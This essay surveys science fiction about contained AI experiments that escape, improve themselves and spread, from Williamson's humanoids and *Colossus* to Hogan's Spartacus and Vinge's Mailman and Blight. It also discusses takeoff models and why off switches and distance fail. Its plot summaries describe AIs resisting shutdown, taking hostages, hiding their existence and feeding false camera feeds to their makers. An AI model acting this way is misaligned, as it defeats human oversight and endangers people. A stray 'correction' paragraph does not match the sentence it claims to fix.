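# Stories and games in which an AI experiment escapes and a self-improving AI spreads across space

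## What a seed AI is and how the escape story works

*Think Before Asking* is an adventure by Anders Sandberg (2010) for the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*. In it, a company secretly builds a superintelligent question-answering machine on a small moon of Saturn, and the machine breaks out of the simulated worlds that its makers built to hold it. When the players arrive, it is waiting in the ruined laboratory for its next question, and a careless question could set it loose across space.

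The adventure follows a plot that science-fiction writers have used in various forms since the 1940s. Researchers build an AI under guard, the guard fails, the AI improves itself, and it spreads or threatens to spread beyond one planet. This version is unusually well informed. Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, also studied the subject professionally. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists "intelligence explosion" and "oracle AI" among his research topics.

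### The seed and the explosion

In November 1999, Rob Harris scoffed on a mailing list at talk of a seed AI becoming a nemesis of humanity, and compared the idea to the evolution of life. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, replied in a post headed "Re: AI" that he had invented the term "seed AI" and that Harris had it wrong. Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, or overall design. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on.

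Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement would end when the AI reached the limit of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. An AI with nanotechnology could presumably make its own hardware, so it would probably keep improving, but at a different pace. Stories in which the AI reaches other planets usually depend on something like this technology.

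Yudkowsky's claim to have coined "seed AI" rests mostly on his own word. Harris objected that a philosophy list had discussed "seed AI" some eight months before, apparently as a name for artificial life. Yudkowsky (1999), in "Re: seed AI", replied that he had published the term earlier still, and conceded that artificial-life researchers might have reinvented it with another meaning. Later writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, credit Yudkowsky. The meaning has since changed a little. The entry for the term on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, describes an AI that rewrites its code without human help and that may start with very little intelligence. If that is right, a laboratory could have a seed AI and find it unimpressive.

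At least one real program, Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could already modify itself. It consisted almost entirely of rules of thumb, some of which altered other rules, including the rules that did the altering. Yudkowsky (2001) called it in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Eurisko did well in several problem areas, but Ray Solomonoff (1985) reported in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that Lenat could not get it to devise good rules for its own use.

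The idea of self-improving machine intelligence is much older than the term "seed AI". I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described it in a report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

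His better-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The usual word today is superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

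David Chalmers (2016) spells out the middle step of the argument in *The Singularity*. A machine that is better than humans at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that humans could design. Since humans designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning then applies to whatever it designs. Chalmers notes that the sequence continues if every machine does what it is capable of, so an author can stop it by having one machine not do so. The term recursive self-improvement covers both Good's machine, which builds a successor, and Yudkowsky's, which rewrites itself.

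Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and Chalmers both quoted the passage but stopped just before that condition. The condition is the important part for the fiction, because an escape story is more or less what happens when the explosion goes ahead and the condition isn't met. Yudkowsky was not worried about that at all in the 1999 post. Two years later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that failing to make such an AI benevolent would have negative consequences without any fixed limit.

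### How fast

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Much of the plot depends on which of these an author chooses.

Suppose an AI's first cycle of self-improvement takes 12 months, and each later cycle brings the same proportional gain but takes 20% less time than the one before. The second cycle takes 9.6 months and the third about 7.7. The total approaches 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so any number of cycles fits within five years. If every cycle took 12 months, only five would fit in that time.

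| Cycle | Its length, if each is 20% shorter | Months elapsed at its end | Months elapsed if every cycle takes 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 4.9 months | 40.3 | 60 |
| 10 | 1.6 months | 53.6 | 120 |
| 20 | about 5 days | 59.3 | 240 |
| 30 | about 14 hours | 59.9 | 360 |

How the time is divided among the cycles matters more than the total. The first two cycles take nearly two years, and an observer might reasonably conclude that little is happening. All the cycles after the tenth take place in the last six and a half months.

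A third possibility is that each cycle yields less than the last. Suppose the first adds 40% of the AI's original ability, the second 20%, the third 10%, and so on, halving each time. The AI keeps improving, but its total gain never exceeds 80%.

Each case makes an assumption about how much harder the next improvement is to find and how much better the AI has become at finding it. Cycles get shorter if the AI's ability grows faster than the difficulty and nothing outside the AI limits the pace. They stay the same length if ability and difficulty grow at the same rate, or if each cycle has to wait for something that takes a year however capable the AI is, such as a new chip factory. Growth stalls if difficulty grows faster than ability.

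Yudkowsky's 2013 paper covers roughly the same three cases using a number from nuclear physics, k. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies away. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky asks what k would be for intelligence if people or machines used gains in intelligence to make more. He says the comparison is an illustration and proves nothing about minds.

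The argument for a value below one (Yudkowsky's "fizzle") is that most interesting problems require exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only slightly more than one. The argument for a value slightly above one is that the world economy already consists of clever agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown at a roughly steady exponential rate for decades. A single AI would be a small part of that economy. The argument for a true explosion starts from evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the previous step. Humans have also never been able to use the gains from science to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

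None of this settles the matter. Sandberg published a survey of growth models in the same year as his adventure, and Yudkowsky quotes its conclusion: there was "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". One of the few early attempts was Solomonoff's. He let c stand for the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on AI, on a scale where 1 buys a second community of the same size in a year at starting prices. Computing power per dollar normally doubles every four years, but Solomonoff made its growth rate proportional to c, so that more researchers meant faster progress. Put together, this gives

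dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, with A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173.

For any positive R, the c² term makes c infinite after a finite time, about 11 years for R = 0.1 and about 21 and a half for R = 0.01. Solomonoff did not believe c would actually become infinite. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and he settled for a hundredfold growth over those 11 years. The same caution applies to the five-year limit in the example above.

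Yudkowsky had been using a more extreme series since the 1990s. In *Staring Into the Singularity*, an essay he announced on another mailing list (Yudkowsky 1996), computing speed doubles after two years, then after one, then after six months, and the sequence ends in four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a mind can run faster without being more intelligent.

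The best evidence for a stall concerns hardware. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites work from 2022 on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential growth in hardware produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This evidence seems beyond doubt to me, but it covers only the effect of more hardware, and a seed AI is supposed to improve its own design as well. By 2026 AI companies had handed much of their coding to AI, though people still had to direct and check the work.

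(Correction: in the paragraph above, the sentence beginning "This seems" should read "The finding is sound as far as it goes, but it measures what more hardware buys, and a seed AI is supposed to improve its own design as well.")

It can also make sense to plan for a fast takeoff without thinking it likely. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky compares this to planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. Someone designing a safe AI should, like the engineer, assume that it will reach superintelligence within weeks or hours and that nobody will get to shut down a bad first version. Yudkowsky also thought this was the most likely outcome. Novelists have their own reason to prefer a fast takeoff, since it makes a better story. That makes it an obvious candidate for good-story bias,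 the tendency to think a scenario likely because it makes a satisfying plot.

### Holding it

Containment is any arrangement meant to keep an AI from affecting the world except as its makers allow. Examples include a locked room, a missing network cable, a program that censors the AI's messages, and a bomb under the building. Sandberg's researchers use distance, nested simulated worlds, and a warhead. But a perfectly sealed AI is useless, because its makers want something out of it, and any channel that lets this out may let out other things too.

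An oracle is an AI built only to answer questions, not to act, in an attempt to keep this opening as small as possible. The blog post *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?* quotes an essay on Bostrom's use of the term, which goes back to the priestess at Delphi. The essay argues that no sensible society would hand its affairs to an AI and few would build a "genie" that grants wishes, but someone might think a computer with only a speaker or a text channel was safe. That is a plausible guess about people, but the machine might still be unsafe, since finding an answer can itself require action. In an old illustration, an AI turns the solar system into computing machinery to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Yudkowsky discusses this example, though he thought people brought up such scenarios far too often.

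Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or shut down an AI. It can happen without an escape, if an AI still inside the laboratory disables every switch that could shut it down. An AI can also escape without causing a loss of control, if the copy that leaves the laboratory is still easy to delete.

### Four stages

The plot moves through an experiment, a breach, growth and spread. People build an AI and confine it, and then it escapes or somebody lets it out. Growth is the takeoff, when the AI improves itself. It then spreads to other machines and later to other worlds, sometimes by self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. The order varies, and growth often comes before the breach because an AI may need to become more intelligent before it can escape. Some stories end with the spread still only a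 threat.

Six questions make the works comparable:

1. Who built the AI, and why?
2. What did they expect to hold it?
3. What failed?
4. How fast did it grow?
5. How did it travel?
6. What stopped it, if anything did?

The third, how the AI escapes, is usually the most revealing. A story in which it gets out through a flaw in the machine carries a quite different warning from one in which a researcher lets it out, even when the rest of the plot is identical. The last, how the AI is defeated, is awkward for writers because they have described it as cleverer than anyone alive.

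### Why this is not *The Terminator*

The more famous story about dangerous AI is the robot uprising. In the *Terminator* films, the American military puts a computer system, Skynet, in charge of its defences. Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war. Skynet was never confined and already controlled the weapons, so the turning point is its change of attitude. In an escape story, the AI begins with almost no power over the world, and the turning point is the failure of whatever was limiting it. The AI doesn't need to be self-aware, beyond having a working model of its own code.

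Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that rebellion is natural only to evolved creatures. Our ancestors lived in tribes where status decided who ate and who found mates, so they evolved to resent exploitation and to overthrow chiefs. An AI has no such history, so in his view it would not resent people or make speeches about humanity's time being over, though it might still do things that people would call hostile. He attributed such speeches to the "Evil Hollywood AI", his label for Skynet. He listed another film cliché, the newborn AI that takes over the world's computer networks in five minutes, as fairly realistic.

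Many works mix the two plots. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the background of *Eclipse Phase* as a war against rogue AIs that ended only when the AIs escaped to the stars. Sandberg's researchers decide to build another AI in the aftermath of that war.

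## 1947 to 1979: dangerous machines kept at a distance or within reach of a switch

The term "seed AI" dates from the 1990s, but by 1979 novelists had already written each stage of the plot, usually one at a time. They had also tried the two simplest kinds of containment: building the machine so far from home that a disaster would stay where it happened, and giving it an off switch. Two of the best-known machines of the period had neither, and their makers had left out the switch on purpose.

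### Machines that nobody can recall

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947. Underhill sells "mechanicals", unthinking household robots, in a small town. He finds a rival shop staffed by small black robots that call themselves humanoids and work for nothing. They follow a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Soon they have replaced the town's police officers and bank tellers and put Underhill out of business. The humanoids forbid almost every human activity because it might cause an injury. If people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them content.

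Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. Sixty years earlier, on a planet called Wing IV, he discovered a new physical force, and the war that followed destroyed his world. In his grief he built the humanoids to look after people and designed them so that nobody could ever misuse them. The same design prevents anyone, including Sledge, from correcting them. He and Underhill aim a beam at Wing IV to stop the humanoids, but it fails. The humanoids take Sledge away for surgery, after which he remembers nothing of his old life and says he is happy. Underhill goes home and sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

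Williamson's story covers only the last stage, the spread across space. Nothing escapes, and the humanoids never become more intelligent. They travel from Wing IV to every inhabited planet because people live there and might come to harm. Writers normally have to give a machine ambition or hatred to make it cross space, but Williamson needed only machines that carried out an order with no limit on where it applied. He said in a 1991 interview that the story came from the mood after the atomic bomb, when inventions made with the best intentions looked as if they might end in disaster. He also traced its emotional force to his childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long.

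In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, a government deliberately gives up the ability to switch off its computer. Charles Forbin completes a machine inside the Rocky Mountains that will control all the nuclear weapons of the United States of North America. The President gives it that control irrevocably and tells the world so. He thinks an unemotional machine that no enemy can reach and no politician can overrule will make war less likely.

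Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks to talk to it. Forbin is surprised but agrees, because the request seems to fit the computer's defensive mission. The two machines begin with mathematics and are quickly exchanging scientific theories that no human has thought of, too fast for either side to follow. Both governments are alarmed and cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to shoot down the incoming one until the link is restored. The governments give in, but so late that the explosions kill thousands of people when the computers destroy the missiles.

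The governments could switch off the link, but leaving it off was too dangerous. Forbin next tries a slower method, disabling the warheads one by one during routine maintenance. Colossus detects this, explodes one of the tampered warheads in its silo and destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile. It also orders Forbin to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, which is the first step of Good's intelligence explosion, with people doing the construction. At the end Colossus assures Forbin that humanity will come to love it. He answers "Never!", and the book's last word is "Never?"

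Both writers later defeated these machines, but only by adding something that was not in the first story. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, asked Williamson for a longer version in which people win. Williamson had them win with powers of the mind, which he and Campbell later called psionics. In Jones's sequels, Martians immobilise Colossus because they want half of the Earth's oxygen.

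### Distance in *Destination: Void*

Frank Herbert's novel *Destination: Void* gives the fullest early account of the AI experiment itself. It ran in *Galaxy* magazine in August 1965 as "Do I Wake or Dream?" and came out as a book in 1966. Before the story opens, scientists on an island in Puget Sound, on the US Pacific coast, made an artificial consciousness. A message from the site read "Rogue consciousness!" Slaughter followed, and then the island vanished.

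The people in charge decided to continue the work elsewhere. They moved the project to the Moon, and from there they send out starships. Each ship carries a small crew and about three thousand people in hibernation. All are clones, whom the project regards as expendable. The crew grew up in isolation, believing they would settle a planet of the star Tau Ceti after a voyage of centuries, but Tau Ceti has no habitable planet. The ship is a laboratory, and six earlier ships have failed.

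The experiment depends on a crisis, which the planners arrange in advance:

1. A human brain without a body, an "Organic Mental Core", runs the ship, because flying it is too complicated for the crew. Two spare brains are on board.
2. All three brains break down, as the planners intended. Two become catatonic and the third goes mad, and half of the six crew members die.
3. The survivors wake a replacement from hibernation, but four people cannot run the ship by hand for long.
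4. They cannot go home either. If they try to turn back, they know they will receive an order to destroy the ship.
5. The only way left to survive is to turn the ship's computer into a conscious mind that can take over from the dead brains.

Raja Flattery, the crew's chaplain and psychiatrist, knows most of this from the beginning. The planners also chose crew members whose personalities would reinforce each other. Fantasy Literature's review *Destination: Void* praises this part but is otherwise lukewarm about the book. One crew member has bursts of invention because the others keep prodding him, and he gets angrier and more inventive as the pressure rises. The review also points out that nobody on board, or anywhere else, knows what consciousness is. The crew are trying to build something they cannot define, so they can hardly work out beforehand whether it will be safe.

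The experiment may also need the danger in order to work. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert*, a critical study of the novelist, links the book to a recurring idea in his work, that people become fully alive only when they are exposed to death, and extends it to the ship's computer. If that is right, the planners could not have run a safer version, because a machine in no danger would never have woken up. Instead, they move the risk far away and let the clones bear it.

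This is an odd kind of containment, because nobody tries to restrain the machine. Once it wakes, it will have the whole ship. The planners expect failures, and they want the next one to destroy a ship and three thousand clones instead of an island and possibly more. Keeping that distance would be sensible with explosives, since anyone outside the blast radius is safe. The planners treat a rogue mind as if it had a radius too, though their only evidence is one short message and a missing island.

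The seventh crew succeeds, but the mind they make is so powerful that distance is no obstacle to it. It brings them to Tau Ceti without the centuries of travel, provides a planet where they can live, and tells them to decide how they will worship it. In the sequel, *The Jesus Incident* (1979), which Herbert wrote with Bill Ransom, people have turned that command into dogma and call the machine Ship. O'Reilly describes how Ship has been replaying human history repeatedly with small changes, hoping to get humans to understand it. A machine that can restart history could presumably have reached the Moon at any time, so the planners were safe only because it did not want to harm them.

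Herbert meant the religious turn seriously. O'Reilly argues that Herbert saw modern faith in science as following the same pattern as faith in a messiah, since both come from a hunger for security that the universe does not offer. The planners wanted a machine that would take the uncertainty out of a long voyage, but they got a god that made its own demands. Herbert rewrote parts of the book for the 1978 edition to keep up with progress in AI and added chapter headings from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, according to SciFi Mind's *Vintage Science Fiction Month*.

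### The off switch in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*

The program in Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) runs on so many computers that switching off any one of them would do it little harm. Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes it to break into other people's computers over telephone lines. He programs it to seek more storage and avoid detection, then loses track of it. When it contacts him three years later, it has spread through mainframes across North America and become intelligent. The authorities try to destroy it, but the book ends with a sign that they have failed.

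Two years later, James P. Hogan built a novel, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), around that difficulty. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hogan, James P* lists him as a systems-design engineer by profession, and he had also worked for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. He accordingly wrote at some length about which part one would actually unplug.

In the middle of the 21st century, a computer network called TITAN manages much of the world's business. Engineers have added HESPER, a set of routines that let the network teach itself. A survey crew on the Moon asks what resources are available for clearing some ground. The network finds a quick way to do the job, goes ahead without asking anyone, and very nearly kills the crew. It has never learned that people would object to being near the result, and it has no hostile intent.

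Raymond Dyer, who helped develop the technology, has to advise the government on what to do next. Removing the upgrade would leave the world with growing bottlenecks, and extending it might cause worse accidents. *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas*, a reader's essay on the novel at Daily Kos, describes how Dyer finds an answer when he remembers that biologists had once put dangerous research on a space station because a leak on Earth would have been too risky. The government names a nearly finished orbital city Janus, hands it over to an AI called Spartacus, and sends up scientists and soldiers to provoke the AI and see whether they can still turn it off.

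A chapter that Baen Books publishes online explains the test. The risk of letting TITAN grow is acceptable unless the system being tested devises an "unpullable plug", a way to prevent people from deactivating it. Destroying the system before it had met any threat would prove nothing, because it would have no defences. The scientists want to know how good its defences become after repeated attacks.

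So they have to teach Spartacus that it is vulnerable. They switch key parts off and then on again, since a machine that is off can't reason about what has happened to it. The programmers have made it treat each interruption as a mild discomfort. After enough repetitions, it should start trying ways to stop the discomfort, much as a dog does with an itch. On Earth, an ordinary power cut might accidentally have the same effect on TITAN.

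Frank Wescott, one of Dyer's colleagues, thinks the project is a waste of money. He argues that if the machine's power runs through a hand-operated switch, the machine cannot stop a person from throwing it. Before the team leaves for Janus, another scientist, Fred Hayes, shows the group a small automatic machine that makes parts under the direction of a supervising computer, and challenges them to stop it. One of them pulls out a circuit cartridge. A repair drone flies out of a wall rack and fits a new one, and the machine starts again.

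Wescott says only people can repair many faults, and Dyer invites him to demonstrate one. Wescott removes a cartridge, cuts the data connection so that the supervisor cannot diagnose the machine, and removes a second cartridge. One drone plugs itself in to investigate, another looks for damage with its cameras, and a third reconnects the cable. He throws a cable in the bin, and a drone brings a new one. He takes out the main motor, and a drone like a small forklift truck fetches a spare. He puts an axe through the data line in the wall, and the drones lay a new length. When he tries to jam their radio signals, the supervisor changes frequency faster than he can.

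Wescott wins by deactivating the supervising computer, so he was right about a single machine. But TITAN has thousands of computers, any of which could be the one in control, and if people disabled that one, the network would replace it. People would have to break equipment faster than the drones could repair it, everywhere at once. They could in principle cut the power to the entire planet, but by then the network would be running transport, the power supply and life support, so a shutdown would harm people at least as much as the network. That dependence would protect TITAN in the way that missiles protected Colossus.

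An obvious objection to the test is that the scientists create the danger they are looking for, by giving Spartacus both its drones and a reason to defend itself. Dyer answers the part about drones. He says they only stand for the control over its surroundings that any such system will have in a few years, and he wants to know how far it could take that control. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but he would learn more if Spartacus defeated the switch, which would prove that such a thing can happen, than if it failed, which would show only that one system, of one size, failed within the time allowed. That failure would not justify Hayes's claim to the others that they could then upgrade TITAN "without any further worries".

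Dyer is also too confident when he reassures the team that Janus is full of hidden overrides that the people know about and the system does not. Hayes has just shown them that the system's drones inspect its hardware with cameras, trace faults and rewire whatever they find, so hidden wiring seems a poor safeguard.

Life on Janus is pleasant at first, with Spartacus running everything. When the interruptions begin, Spartacus does not understand them, but it gradually infers that something outside itself is causing them. It tries to carry on with its work, the people try to stop it, and both sides escalate until people start to die. According to the publisher's summary of the reprint in *Cyber Rogues* (Hogan 2015), the last resort is to shut the system down and destroy the station, and Spartacus may carry the fight to Earth before anyone can do so. Before either happens, Spartacus recognises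 that the creatures it has been fighting are thinking beings like itself, and it stops. Daily Kos calls this a happy ending, against nearly impossible odds, that makes sense within the story.

The reviewer TC (1999) was less satisfied with *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, complaining that the battle takes over so early that Hogan never answers his opening question, whether an AI would be a threat. That seems half right. TC takes the premise to be that intelligence brings self-awareness, which brings a survival instinct. But in the chapter on the test, the will to survive comes from people who program a machine to dislike interruption and then keep interrupting it. Hogan does answer the question for that machine, since pulling the plug would not have saved anyone, but he leaves open whether an unprovoked AI would have fought.

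### What each assumes about speed and reach

Distance can protect people even from an AI that improves very quickly. If an AI on a remote ship becomes superintelligent in an afternoon, people at home are no worse off than if it had taken a year, provided that it can't reach them. That is often a fair assumption for anything that has to travel as a physical object, such as a robot or a warhead. But a radio message takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Earth from the Moon, and would take about 12 years from Tau Ceti. The makers could refuse to listen, but then Herbert's planners would not learn how to make a conscious machine, which is the purpose of their experiment.

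People who rely on a switch make almost the opposite assumption. They accept that the machine may be able to do a great deal of damage, but expect it to be slow enough for people to act first and to stay where the switch can reach it. If the staff need an hour to notice a problem and a day to agree on a shutdown, a program that takes ten minutes to copy itself to another computer could do so 150 times before anyone touched the switch. A machine that improved itself as fast as Yudkowsky later thought likely would become harder to outwit during those 25 hours.

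Unlike distance, a switch also becomes less effective with use. Each time the scientists on Janus use theirs, Spartacus learns something about how they do it, but if they never used it, they would not know whether it worked.

Hogan's scientists use both distance and a switch, which works better than either alone. Because the station is far from Earth, they can discover that the switch doesn't work without putting Earth at immediate risk. The distance only helps during the test, though, because if Spartacus passes, the government will install the improved system in TITAN, on Earth. Sandberg's researchers in *Think Before Asking* never plan to bring their machine home from its moon of Saturn, but they still have to talk to it.

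Distance and an off switch are not much use against a machine that asks for something reasonable. Colossus requested a connection to Guardian rather than breaking into the line, and Forbin, who knew more about Colossus than anyone alive, agreed after thinking it over.

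## 1981 to 1993: Vernor Vinge and the superintelligence released from an archive

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, finished his short novel *True Names* in January 1980 and published it in 1981. Nobody in the story can switch off its AI because they don't know it exists, though it has been loose for years.

### The Mailman

Roger Pollack writes interactive novels for a living. He is also Mr. Slippery, one of a group of hackers who meet in a computer network they experience as a magical landscape. They hide their real names, since anyone who learns one can blackmail its owner. Federal agents have learned Pollack's and force him to help them find the Mailman, a mysterious figure who seems to be taking over the government.

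The agents discovered this by luck, because a few departments still kept their main records on paper and the computer versions no longer matched. For thirty years the government had been handing its planning to computers, which allocated resources and suggested laws. Investigators could check only the older departments, where they found tampering in about 30% of the decision programs but could not tell who was benefiting.

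The Mailman talks to the hackers through a teleprinter and takes between an hour and a week to reply. It recruits some of them by promising real political power. One recruit supposedly gets control of Venezuela, but Erythrina, one of the most skilled hackers, suspects that he is dead and that a program is impersonating him. To fight the Mailman, she and Mr. Slippery take over so much of the world's computing power that they briefly become superhuman. They destroy the Mailman and then give up the power.

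Erythrina later works out what it was. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency, the US agency for codes and electronic spying, had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a small core program that would live inside a large system and slowly grow in power and awareness, whatever mistakes the operators made. Their managers cancelled the project because it was expensive and because they feared creating a Frankenstein's monster or losing their own jobs. Erythrina guesses that somebody carelessly left a copy running. The copy kept doing its job of protecting the system from everyone, including the owners.

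Nobody was looking for the Mailman, a program that had officially ceased to exist. It grew gradually, along with the networks around it, so people watching for a fast takeoff would have missed it. Its slowness also helped hide that it was a program. The hackers knew many programs that imitated people, and all of them became repetitive in a long conversation. The Mailman needed hours of computing for a few seconds of conscious thought, so it never conversed live, and it left anything urgent to simpler programs. Over several years it was conscious for only fifteen or twenty hours. If "several" means three, that is less than three seconds in every hour.

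At the end, Pollack visits Erythrina with a gun, afraid that she has become a second Mailman. She turns out to be Debby Charteris, a frail old woman who has had a stroke. She has adapted the Mailman's core program to hold a human personality and is gradually moving herself into the network. Pollack decides to trust her. The ending is warm, but it leaves the world depending on one person's good nature, and copies of the original program may still be hidden in the network.

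Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition of *True Names*. He expected people to be tempted to build programs that make themselves more powerful, partly so that people could avoid working out what they want. A slight accident of design could then put the machine's goals ahead of people's. His examples included "With Folded Hands", *Colossus* and the Mailman.

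### The Zones of Thought

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (Vinge 1992) combines the experiment, the escape, the AI's growth and its spread in one novel. Vinge also changes the laws of physics, dividing the galaxy into four regions, the Zones of Thought, that determine how intelligent anything inside them can be.

| Zone | Where it is | What is possible there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic core | Only minimal intelligence; even simple automation fails |
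| Slow Zone | Farther out, including Earth | Human intelligence, but no truly intelligent machines and nothing faster than light |
| Beyond | The outer galaxy | Intelligent machines, faster-than-light ships and a network linking many civilisations |
| Transcend | The outermost stars and the space past them | Superintelligences, known as Powers |

Conditions also vary within a Zone. Near the bottom of the Beyond, starships cover only about a light-year a day, but they go faster farther out. Machines from the Transcend work less well as they descend. The characters do not know whether the Zones are natural or artificial.

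Ravna Bergsndot, a librarian and one of the main characters, compares the galaxy to an ocean. People live in the depths, and the Powers at the surface can fish for them or poison the upper levels but cannot effectively reach them. A Power that entered the Slow Zone would no longer be a Power, and would probably be dead. She thinks human-level intelligence would probably not exist without this protection. The planners in Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* had also counted on distance for safety, but the mind they made could cross it at will.

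### How the Blight gets out

Straumli Realm is a young human colony at the top of the Beyond. Its explorers find an archive just inside the Transcend, in a room deep under the surface of a barren world. The archive has been cut off for perhaps five billion years. They set up a laboratory, the High Lab, and bring their families. They plan to stay one to five years, learn a secret or two that will make the colony rich, and sell the location.

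They joke about the mummy's curse, but they take precautions. They work far from home, use their own computers and postpone any link to the wider network. They reason that an old library is not alive and has no machinery of its own. But the library contains instructions, which Vinge calls "recipes", and they follow them.

1. The recipes help the researchers organise the data and build a local network faster than anything at home. They keep adding equipment until their original computers are merely the front end of a system that they do not understand.
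2. The archive suggests a safety precaution that leaves the High Lab without fresh supplies for six months and with only two ships. This is part of a trap.
3. After a year or so, the network becomes superintelligent, almost without anyone noticing. This is the Blight. It feeds the researchers false camera pictures and false messages from home.
4. Some of them become suspicious, including a couple named Arne and Sjana Olsndot. They talk in an airless tunnel with their helmets touching, though the Blight is probably listening even there.
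5. The suspicious researchers put their children into frozen sleep aboard a freighter and prepare an armed frigate for the adults. The Blight lets them continue, because it is not quite ready and still has some use for them.

They also have help from inside the network. The researchers had started programs that copied human minds, and the copies of Arne and Sjana are still free. The two copies realise that the archive held something besides the Blight, possibly an antidote, and make their own plan.

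The Blight is less than an hour from completion when the frigate and the freighter take off. It checks the inventory and finds that somebody loaded a data container onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier. It abandons its schedule and, within ten seconds, changes more than a human civilisation would in ten thousand years. It gets into the frigate's computers through a sensor the crew need for their jump to safety. The interference ruins the jump and destroys the ship. The Blight ignores the freighter, which carries the Olsndots, more than three hundred children and the real antidote, the Countermeasure.

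The researchers build the archive's new body themselves, one sensible step at a time. They recognise the danger late because nothing looks like a breach, and by then the archive controls what they see.

Vinge recalls in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that in an early draft, Straumli Realm was an empire that released the Blight in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war. He dropped this idea because Ravna's part of the plot was weak, so the revision isn't evidence that he changed his mind about AI. Still, the published version is a more uncomfortable warning, because the researchers believe they are being careful, whereas a desperate empire would know that it was gambling.

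### The spread and the Countermeasure

Straumli Realm cheerfully announces to the network that the archive is safe and that no Power is involved, and apologises that communications will be down for at least a hundred hours. Experts elsewhere soon realise that something terrible has happened, but class the Blight as a kind of hostile Power that appears about once a century and normally lasts ten years. Their records do not go back far enough to include the last time it was awake.

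The Blight takes over Straumli Realm and then other civilisations in the Beyond, seizing their archives and controlling their people's minds. It attacks Relay, the communications centre where Ravna works, and kills Old One, a Power that has been investigating it. The Skroderiders are plantlike beings who depend on ancient wheeled machines, and the Blight can control any of them through these machines. Ravna learns this while two Skroderiders are helping her. Meanwhile, a rumour spreads across the network that humans carry the Blight, and fanatics destroy Ravna's home, the largest human civilisation in the Beyond.

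The freighter has landed near the bottom of the Beyond, on a planet of doglike creatures with medieval technology. Each small pack shares a single mind. One faction kills Arne and Sjana and keeps their son, Jefri, while their daughter, Johanna, ends up with its enemies. Ravna goes to find the children with the two Skroderiders and Pham Nuwen, a man from the Slow Zone whom Old One has rebuilt from a wreck. The Blight sends a fleet after them. Old One put information into Pham's mind before it died, which he uses to start the Countermeasure.

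The Countermeasure moves the Zones. It first draws the nearby boundary inward, so that conditions around the planet briefly resemble those near the Transcend, and the sun goes dark to power the change. Then the Slow Zone surges outward for thousands of light-years. The Blight's fleet, thirty light-years away, loses its faster-than-light drive and will need thousands of years to arrive. Pham dies. Vinge never explains how the Countermeasure moves a Zone. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* calls it a "McGuffin", an object that exists mainly to give characters something to chase.

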